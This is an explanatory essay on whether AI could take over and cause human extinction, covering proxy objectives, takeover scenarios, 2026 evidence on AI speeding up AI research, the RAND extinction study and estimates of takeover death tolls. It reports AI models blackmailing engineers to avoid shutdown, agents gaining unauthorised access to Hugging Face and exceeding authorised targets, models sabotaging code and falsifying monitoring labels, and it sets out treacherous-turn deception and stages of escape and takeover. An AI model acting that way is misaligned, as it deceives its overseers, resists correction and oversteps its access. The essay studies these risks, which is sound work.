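The AI seems to succeed at first, because food is scarce and making more of it helps everyone. After food reaches 50, every increase in the AI's score leaves people worse off, and at the maximum score there is no water left.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an AI keeps improving its score until it settles in some final state, every good the score omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If any more of a good remained, the AI could turn a little of it into something that raises its score. They also show that, roughly, welfare will fall below any given level if the omitted good can fall far enough and gains in one good cannot make up for unlimited losses of another. If food could fully replace water, so that welfare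 was food plus water and the two totalled 100, welfare would stay at 100 as the AI turned water into food.

They illustrate the problem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the wellbeing of the community, but the system's objective includes only the first two. Welfare is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best mix gives each 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement drives the other two to zero, and welfare falls to about 14.

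The AI in this model pursues a fixed objective forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the objective as they see the results, for instance by adding water to the objective when water begins to run short. That works only if the AI is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct its goals or shut it down. Proxy failure could cause extinction only if the AI also controlled something people can't live without and people couldn't take back control in time.

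Thorstad doubts that future systems would make such crude mistakes. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Language models understand instructions far better than the agent with the bucket did, but what a model says it would do is weak evidence of how it would behave while trying to finish a difficult task.

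### What do current models do?

Experiments with fictional scenarios show how far a model's behavior can depart from its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes 2025 tests in which AI models from several companies faced ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. The tests don't measure how often models would do this in ordinary use. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers".

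Kutasov and colleagues then looked for training that would prevent such behaviour. Using older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. So good values can carry over to new situations, contrary to the most pessimistic view of training. But a high score may mean only that a model has learned to handle that kind of test.

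The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was closer to instrumental convergence in practice, because OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access while working on assigned tasks. OpenAI later built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a newer model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

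That is a large improvement, but Astra can often detect when it is being tested. The AI newsletter Transformer reported in September 2026 that the evaluation company Apollo Research considered its tests of Astra somewhat useless for this reason.

In four case studies that Anthropic published, leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. Findings like these are good evidence that training can produce behaviour developers didn't intend. They are much weaker evidence for the degree of misalignment that extinction would require, because none shows a model with a lasting goal that it would sacrifice humanity to achieve. Sabotage and false labels could still add to the risk if developers rely on AI to help make its successors safe, because they could end up with a more powerful system whose faults they don't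 know about.

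## How would an AI take control?

Most takeover scenarios go through the same four stages. First, AI systems become much more capable. Second, at least one of them has aims that conflict with human survival, and either it hides those aims or nobody acts on the warning signs. Third, it gains access to money, computers and people. Fourth, humans lose the ability to reverse the outcome, even if they finally understand what is going on.

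Four works cover these stages in detail. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the classic version in 2014. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out an argument with six premises and gives each a probability. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain month by month. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, includes a story about an AI called Sable.

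### A jump in capability

Bostrom's scenario begins with a *seed AI*, which at first needs human programmers to improve it. Eventually it becomes better at designing AI than they are and takes over the work, which starts the intelligence explosion that Good had imagined. Bostrom summed up the speed of the process as

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making an AI smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how much of that effort each improvement takes. A self-improving AI supplies more effort as it gets smarter, so progress accelerates unless further improvements get harder at least as quickly. Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence was more likely to take between minutes and a few years than decades.

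*AI 2027* has a slower start. In the story, AI takes over OpenBrain's coding in March 2027. The company runs 200,000 copies of its best system, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. By September, a system called Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, and algorithms are improving about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone.

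In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company gives an AI called Sable an enormous amount of computing power for one night to work on famous math problems, and Sable spends part of that time thinking about its own situation. It becomes superintelligent only much later.

Carlsmith's argument requires only that by 2070 people can build AI that makes plans, understands what power would allow it to do, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

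### Hidden aims

Bostrom calls the danger at this stage the *treacherous turn*. A weak AI with bad aims has a reason to cooperate, because people will shut it down or retrain it if it doesn't. Once it is strong enough to prevent that, it no longer has that reason. Developers would therefore see good behaviour during testing from both a friendly AI and a patient unfriendly one.

Sable deceives its makers completely, but OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned and is trying to make its successor serve Agent-4's goals. A memo about this leaks to the press, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only months behind. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 and everyone eventually dies, and in the other, it slows down and switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives.

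Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on deception, though deception would strengthen it. A company that suspects its AI is faulty might still release it because the AI is profitable, or because a competitor is about to release something similar.

### Access and the point of no return

Bostrom's AI gathers resources in secret and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. A copy of Sable escapes its makers' control and acquires money, hardware and human helpers. In *AI 2027*, people hand over most of the power. The AI gives officials excellent advice, runs businesses well and designs robots everybody wants, so each new permission seems sensible at the time.

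In 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that AI systems far short of superintelligence can get access that nobody meant to give them. But keeping access against determined opposition is very different from gaining it, and there is no sign that the agents could have done so once people started looking.

For Bostrom, the point of no return comes when an AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. Sable passes that point when the survivors of a plague it secretly started come to depend on AI for medicine and labour. *AI 2027* has no such dramatic moment. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace deal and build a joint successor that pretends to serve both countries. By the time it turns on people in 2030, it has a robot economy that can run without them. The last real chance to stop it was probably the committee's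 decision in 2027.

Carlsmith considers whether people could stop power-seeking AI systems that had already done more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. People would surely try, with help from other AI systems, but Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that the problem would still grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power.

### What does each account depend on?

| Account | Premise it leans on most | What would weaken it most |
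|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Self-improvement puts one system far ahead of everyone else | Slow progress, or progress that spreads quickly |
| Carlsmith | Safe AI is much harder to build than attractive but unsafe AI, and people fail to correct the results | Early accidents that lead to effective safeguards |
| *AI 2027* | AI automates AI research within months, and rivalry makes people ignore warnings | Bottlenecks in research, or governments willing to slow down |
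| Yudkowsky and Soares | An AI deceives its makers, and humanity gets no second attempt | Reliable ways to detect deception, or failures that people can recover from |

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the Sable story as a prediction. An amateur who plays a chess champion can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it, and they think humanity would be in the same position. Their conclusion is therefore hard to refute by finding fault with the plot, but it depends heavily on the analogy. In chess both players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI would start without an army or legal rights, on computers that somebody else owns.

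Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI share the book's outlook in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when AI is so advanced that people couldn't recover from a failure. If so, years of fixing smaller failures would be poor preparation.

Bostrom's scenario of a single leading system depends on rapid AI progress. If AI research accelerates as AI improves, a rival who starts a few months behind falls further and further behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds the same reasoning among people who expect the first country with advanced AI to dominate the world. They accept the jump in capability but assume that the AI's owners will stay in control of it.

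Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, rejects the idea of a lasting lead because he expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry quickly. He also expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that filters sometimes fail and that one failure would be enough. The two agree about what AI can do today and that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from mistakes.

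LeCun's defence also requires the assistants to be trustworthy. If developers train all AI systems in similar ways, the assistants could have the same faults as the systems they defend against.

### Would self-improvement keep accelerating?

Suppose an AI's research ability doubles in 12 months, and the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work. The AI now works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months. The one after that takes less than 7 months, and if the pattern continued, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 48 months. If each doubling needed three times as much work as the last, they would take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow down instead of leading to an intelligence explosion.

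The example assumes that research goes twice as fast when the AI is twice as able. But research also depends on experiments, which need computers. If doubling the AI's ability without adding computers speeds up research by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, then the 9-month doubling takes nearly 13 months, and progress slows down instead of exploding.

Thorstad's 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* gives several reasons to expect something like the slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find. Engineers have kept doubling the density of computer chips, but each doubling now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part. Chips can't keep shrinking once their components are a few atoms wide. And in chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly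 steady gains in performance. Thorstad adds that the claim that AI will improve itself until it is far beyond humans is extraordinary, and that its supporters need to provide much stronger evidence than they have so far.

Supporters can reply that the number of human researchers grows by a few percent a year, while a company can copy an AI researcher as many times as its computers allow. Chipmakers did not have that option in the past. Physical limits must exist, but nothing suggests that they lie near human intelligence, so an intelligence explosion could end far above it.

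Thorstad gives strong reasons not to be confident that there will be an intelligence explosion. They do less to rule out a takeover, because Carlsmith's argument would still hold if AI improved steadily for another 40 years.

### Did AI speed up AI research in 2026?

For a decade, there was little direct evidence on this dispute. Then, between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

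METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

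A speed-up supports the self-improvement scenario only if AI caused it. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

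Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which helps build better AI still.)

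Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Better software and more training compute both make AI more capable. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
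2. Software progress needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so software that improves 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, keeping up the pace might take a tenfold increase.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which is consistent with the tenfold figure. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation is that AI would become superintelligent within a year.

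Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that AI did most of the work. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computers for experiments, and some of the speed-up then comes from the computers. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This wouldn't make the speed-up any less real, but a feedback loop that needs ever more chips can turn only as fast as somebody can manufacture and pay for them.

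Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). A doubling without extra growth in compute is evidence against economists who thought that a shortage of compute would cancel out almost any gain in labour, though the shortage could still start to slow progress later. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson thinks full automation would make it two to three times as fast, and that society can't handle that.

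The assessment led the *AI 2027* team to shorten their timelines sharply. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive before 2029. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) all expected one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. They may be right, but this is a large change in forecast to base on an estimate whose best evidence is secret.

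By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on its newest model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

The two findings can both be true. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or Google may have been slower to benefit. Google's experience also fits Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, since automating parts of the work may not speed up the whole if something else sets the pace. But in late November Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, according to *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技.

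Faster research does not by itself give an AI control. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The 2026 evidence makes the jump in capability more plausible but provides almost no information about whether models have hidden aims.

### Is AI a normal technology?

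In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that takeover stories overlook the gap between what a technology can do and what people let it do. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital or an army will want an AI to succeed in less important jobs before trusting it with more important ones, and an AI with badly wrong goals would presumably fail in one of those earlier jobs.

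They also distinguish intelligence from power. Humans are powerful largely because of their tools and institutions, and AI is another tool humans can use. They also doubt that any AI could do much better than trained people with AI assistance in some areas, such as forecasting political events, where luck limits how well anyone can predict. Perfect alignment isn't the only protection, because engineers already limit what software has permission to do, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off.

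The treacherous turn is a reply to the argument about track records. A record of good behaviour is reassuring only if an unaligned AI would have misbehaved when it had the chance, and a patient one would wait. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and solve. That may be difficult, because the newest models can often distinguish tests from real use.

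Cautious institutions adopt technology slowly when they can, but the committee in *AI 2027* believes that competition prevents it from doing so. Whether real governments and companies would act like that committee depends on the people running them, and the speed of an AI program isn't enough to predict it.

METR's assessment is consistent with most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since they never denied that AI could improve quickly in the laboratory. But it does expose a gap in their argument, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research the day the model is ready, without waiting for hospitals, armies or regulators. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay AI from gaining power over the world, but it offers little protection against an AI that deceives its developers and influences the design of its successors.

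## Could an AI in control kill everyone, and would it?

Killing all humans is harder than ruling them. About eight billion people live on Earth, some in places outsiders rarely reach, and even the worst wars and plagues in history left survivors. So whether an AI takeover would cause extinction depends on what the AI could do once in power, and on whether it would have any reason to kill people or keep them alive.

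### The RAND study

One of the few detailed studies of whether AI could kill everyone came from researchers who doubted the danger. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They did not examine whether AI would try to cause extinction.

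They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They considered governments giving AI a part in launch decisions, AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and AI gaining control of the weapons without permission. But even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads exploded, people are too numerous and too spread out for the blasts to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

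The team found engineered disease harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand would be enough to revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. The AI would have to find and kill them too, while the workers who ran its power stations were dying. The team could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but they did not rule it out.

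Deliberately heating the planet came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. Extra carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles, but much stronger greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team calling this "a true extinction threat", though they found it unclear what AI would contribute. They also acknowledged that an attacker could combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

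In their view, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident. Still, he thought somebody might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposed halting AI development and preferred precautions, such as cutting nuclear arsenals and watching for pandemics, that would also help against other dangers.

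Current AI falls well short of this list. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

The RAND study is good evidence that extinction is hard to cause, a difficulty that many takeover stories cover in only a sentence. It is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would fail, because the study's hypothesis was about whether AI is *conclusively* a threat. That hypothesis could stand even if the threat was quite likely, and two of the three cases left extinction possible.

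### An AI with no deadline

In the RAND scenarios, the killing starts while humans are still in charge. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to reduce such risks, argued that conquerors usually take control first. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one for every 8,000 people in the country. The Observatory argued that an AI in control could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". It could order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest, and if one method failed, it would have billions of years to try others.

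An AI in control would no longer face several of the obstacles the RAND team found. An isolated community might survive an epidemic because the attacker couldn't reach it before the attacker's infrastructure failed. An AI that owned the world's robots and power stations could search for survivors for centuries, and it would no longer need to hide what it was doing. But the RAND team thought that the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down if enough people died, so an AI in control would first have to build a replacement that could run without human workers.

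One reader objected that the Observatory had unfairly changed the terms of the argument, because control does not make nuclear weapons any deadlier. The weapons are no deadlier, but the number of people who survive the first attack matters less if the attacker can keep attacking.

Rotterdam shows how few deaths a conquest can require, but it is a weaker example of what a conqueror does next. Once the occupiers controlled the country, their aims determined whom they killed. They wanted most of the Dutch alive and working, but they murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. Control of the state's registers and railways made this much easier.

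### Death as a side effect

Vermeer's conclusion that extinction could not happen by accident is doubtful once an AI is in control. People can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, and they need clean air, water and farmland. Machines don't depend on these conditions in the same way, and an AI expanding its industry might destroy them without aiming to harm anyone, as the builders of a dam drown the animals in the valley.

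Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone by default. His examples in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* include machines boiling the oceans, taking apart living things for energy and materials, or killing people who are slightly in the way.

An AI's industry could in principle boil the oceans with its waste heat. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Suppose an AI doubled its industry's energy use every year, starting from humanity's present level and drawing on a source such as nuclear fusion. After nine years, the extra heat would equal about 9% of the absorbed sunlight. The power that a warm body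 radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth would end up about 6°C warmer on average. The heat produced after twelve years would eventually warm it by about 40°C, to an average of 55°C. The oceans would delay the warming, and the estimate ignores changes in clouds and ice, but a few more doublings would outweigh any such correction.

People could also starve in a machine-run economy without an AI takeover. But after a takeover, they could not vote, strike or legislate to stop the economy from expanding.

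### Why an indifferent AI might use everything

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two reasons why an AI that cared nothing for people would not leave them alone. First, it could use the energy in living things and in the Sun. It might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a *Dyson sphere*), and the Earth would freeze. Second, people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. Soares thinks killing people seems easier than watching them forever.

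In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to leave a gap in its solar collectors for them, even though the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but he doesn't do so unless he has some reason to.

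People could not count on buying their sunlight either. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. But this *law of comparative advantage* compares trading with producing everything at home, not with taking the other side's land. Suppose a farmer grows $10 worth of food a day on a plot where machines could make $1,000 worth of goods. The AI could gain at most $10 a day by trading with the farmer, but $1,000 a day by taking the plot. Yudkowsky points out that the law did not protect horses when cars arrived, because a horse's work was not always worth the price of its hay.

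A less ambitious AI might be satisfied with a few power stations. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at building such an AI, because persistence is part of what makes an AI good at difficult problems. He cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The computer had failed to start, so o1 found another flaw in the test, started the computer itself and got the text. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were persistent on a larger scale. But these systems were working on finite tasks, and a model retrieving one piece of text has no obvious use for all the Sun's energy.

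More fundamentally, Yudkowsky argues that training might give an AI a hundred different desires, at least one of which would probably be insatiable. If so, the AI would always have a use for more energy, however modest its other desires were.

### How little would it cost to spare people?

Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping humans alive could take a tiny share of the Sun's energy, by Yudkowsky's own figures. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, while the Sun produces about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

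| What the AI leaves for people | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The energy their bodies use | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1 part in 480 trillion |
| All the energy humanity uses today | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 part in 19 trillion |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 part in 2.2 billion |

The first row is too optimistic, because people need more than food and crops capture only a small part of the sunlight that hits them. The amount in the third row would preserve the whole natural world, and it is still less than a billionth of the total.

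A more serious problem is that an AI would at first have only the Earth, not the whole Sun, and keeping the Earth's climate livable might require it to give up most of the industry it could otherwise build. Christiano and Greenblatt therefore measure the loss as a delay in the AI's expansion into space. Christiano guesses that the delay would be "more like a month than a year", and Greenblatt thinks it would probably be less than a month. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so a one-month delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of the Sun's remaining output.

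This calculation assumes a patient AI. If the AI instead valued everything it could have next year 10% less than the same thing this year, it would lose almost 1% of all it hoped to gain if it waited a month, about half a billion times the patient AI's loss. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people.

Carl Shulman, who also researches the long-term effects of AI, extended the cost argument to Soares's worry that people might build a rival superintelligence. In Shulman's view, a superintelligent civilisation could assign several AI police officers to every human, and they would use little energy compared with the humans. The officers would stop people from building a rival, so the AI would not have to kill anyone to prevent it. This seems right for an AI that has already won completely, but one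 that had only just gained an advantage might not be able to spare that many officers.

Greenblatt and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely an AI is to want people alive, even slightly. They agree that an AI that did want this could easily spare the resources. They also agree that if a completely indifferent AI had all the power, people would die, even if keeping them alive would take few resources.

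### Would an AI care a little?

Christiano argues that the intelligent beings we know often care a little about others. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, on strangers they hardly care about and on gods they don't believe in. An AI might also come to care slightly about people, because the process that gives it its preferences is likely to be messy, and people are both its creators and an important part of the world it learns about. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a little, but he thinks 10% is too low.

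Soares thinks getting an AI to care even slightly about humans is almost as hard as aligning it fully. An AI might care a little about something *like* humans and build that instead, much as people who love wild animals might redesign nature to remove its cruelty if they could. Soares would count this as killing us, even if the replacements were happy.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argue from similar premises. If an AI ends up with a hundred unrelated desires, one may well be insatiable, as Yudkowsky says, and one may favour keeping people alive, as Christiano hopes. Christiano's hope requires a more specific desire, because there are many ways to want more energy and far fewer ways to want the existing eight billion people to go on living in a way they would accept. But developers put much effort into training AI to be considerate towards people and hardly any into training it to want more energy,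 so counting the ways to have each desire doesn't show how likely it is to arise.

An AI that didn't care about people might still expect to gain from sparing them. It could meet aliens who did care and would trade for living humans or stored copies of their brains. Some writers also propose *acausal trade*, a bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. In Christiano's example, a civilisation that kept control of its own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people as a precaution.

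Soares accepts that a sale to aliens is plausible but finds some of the reasoning about acausal trade confused. Relying on either would be unwise. For a sale to happen, aliens would have to exist, meet the AI and care about humans in particular, rather than prefer that it use the resources for a trillion happier creatures. One reader of Greenblatt's notes raised this objection and put the chance that an AI would have any of these reasons to spare people at no more than 10–15%.

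### Killing during the takeover

A small concern for people would protect them from an AI that was merely expanding its industry, but would do little for them if killing them helped the AI win a war. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. If all the systems slowed down by a few days to spare people, they would lose almost nothing, but one that slowed down alone could lose everything to a rival. Weaker systems might also kill many people to make a threat credible, or because they had no safer way to stop human resistance.

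An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might kill more people than a vastly superior one, because it might have to fight for its position, whereas the superior system could disarm people and leave them alive. Greenblatt similarly expects more deaths if the AI is less powerful. But a weaker AI might also have a reason to limit the killing, because it would need human allies until it could manage without them.

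John Clark Levin agrees that fighting matters but draws a bleaker conclusion. In a 2026 post in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, he argues that people would fight back rather than watch the oceans boil, and would either defeat the AI early, with few deaths, or threaten it enough that it exterminated them. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and hospitals can keep deaths in an epidemic low until they are full.

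Levin compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that half the passengers survive. Similarly, few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would lead it to kill about half of humanity.

The argument from resistance is strongest for a moderately powerful AI. If Shulman is right that guarding people would take few resources, a much stronger AI could prevent an uprising without killing anyone. But Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options so calmly. When current models defy people, they often seem to have slipped into a delusional or deliberately malicious character, and a superintelligence that did the same might kill people even if this badly damaged its own interests.

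### The estimates

Several of these writers have estimated what would happen *if* misaligned AI took over, but they estimated different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Writer | Outcome, given a takeover | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Billions of people die | about 50% |
| Greenblatt, first estimate | More than 99% of people die | 50% |
| | Everyone dies | 33% |
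| Greenblatt, first revision | More than 99% of people die | 20% |
| Greenblatt, later notes | Everyone dies | 25% |
| | Average share of people who die | 50% |
| Levin | Average share of people who die | 89% |

In later notes, Greenblatt shows how to arrive at such a figure. He gives an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about an 85% chance that this motive would be enough to save them from industrial expansion. Multiplying these gives 72%, so expansion would kill a large share of people in the remaining 28% of cases. He lowers this to 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, and estimates that expansion would kill everyone in 15% of all cases. To this chance of extinction he adds about 5 percentage points for the takeover itself, and another 4 for the possibility that the AI would actively want to kill people or change them beyond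 recognition.

Most of the disagreement is about the first number, the chance that the AI would have a slight motive to spare people. Greenblatt's reader suggested it was at most 15%. If it were 15%, the motive would save people in only about 13% of cases, and industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity in most of the others. No experiment has measured this chance for a system capable of taking over, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort".

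Levin's 89% average death toll depends on what counts as a takeover. Levin puts the overall chance that superintelligence kills everyone, or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, at 29%, the chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people at 8%, and the chance that it kills fewer than 1% at 63%. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, the average death toll across the first two groups is 89%. So Levin seems to count an outcome as a takeover only if more than 1% of people die. Including takeovers that left everyone alive but powerless would lower the average.

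Estimates of the probability of extinction also depend on how extinction and death are defined. Greenblatt counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, and he counts people as alive if an AI has copied their minds into a computer with their consent. Soares would regard most of these "exotic afterlives" as death, so the two could expect the same events and still report different probabilities of extinction.

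Greenblatt, Christiano and Soares all say that the answer would hardly change how much they worry about AI, because even survivors would have lost the future humanity could have had. Shulman objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argues that if death is not nearly certain, saying it is would be misleading, just as it would be for climate activists to say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. The answer also greatly changes estimates of extinction risk. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover makes the risk of extinction by this route 2.5%, while near-certain death makes it almost 10%.

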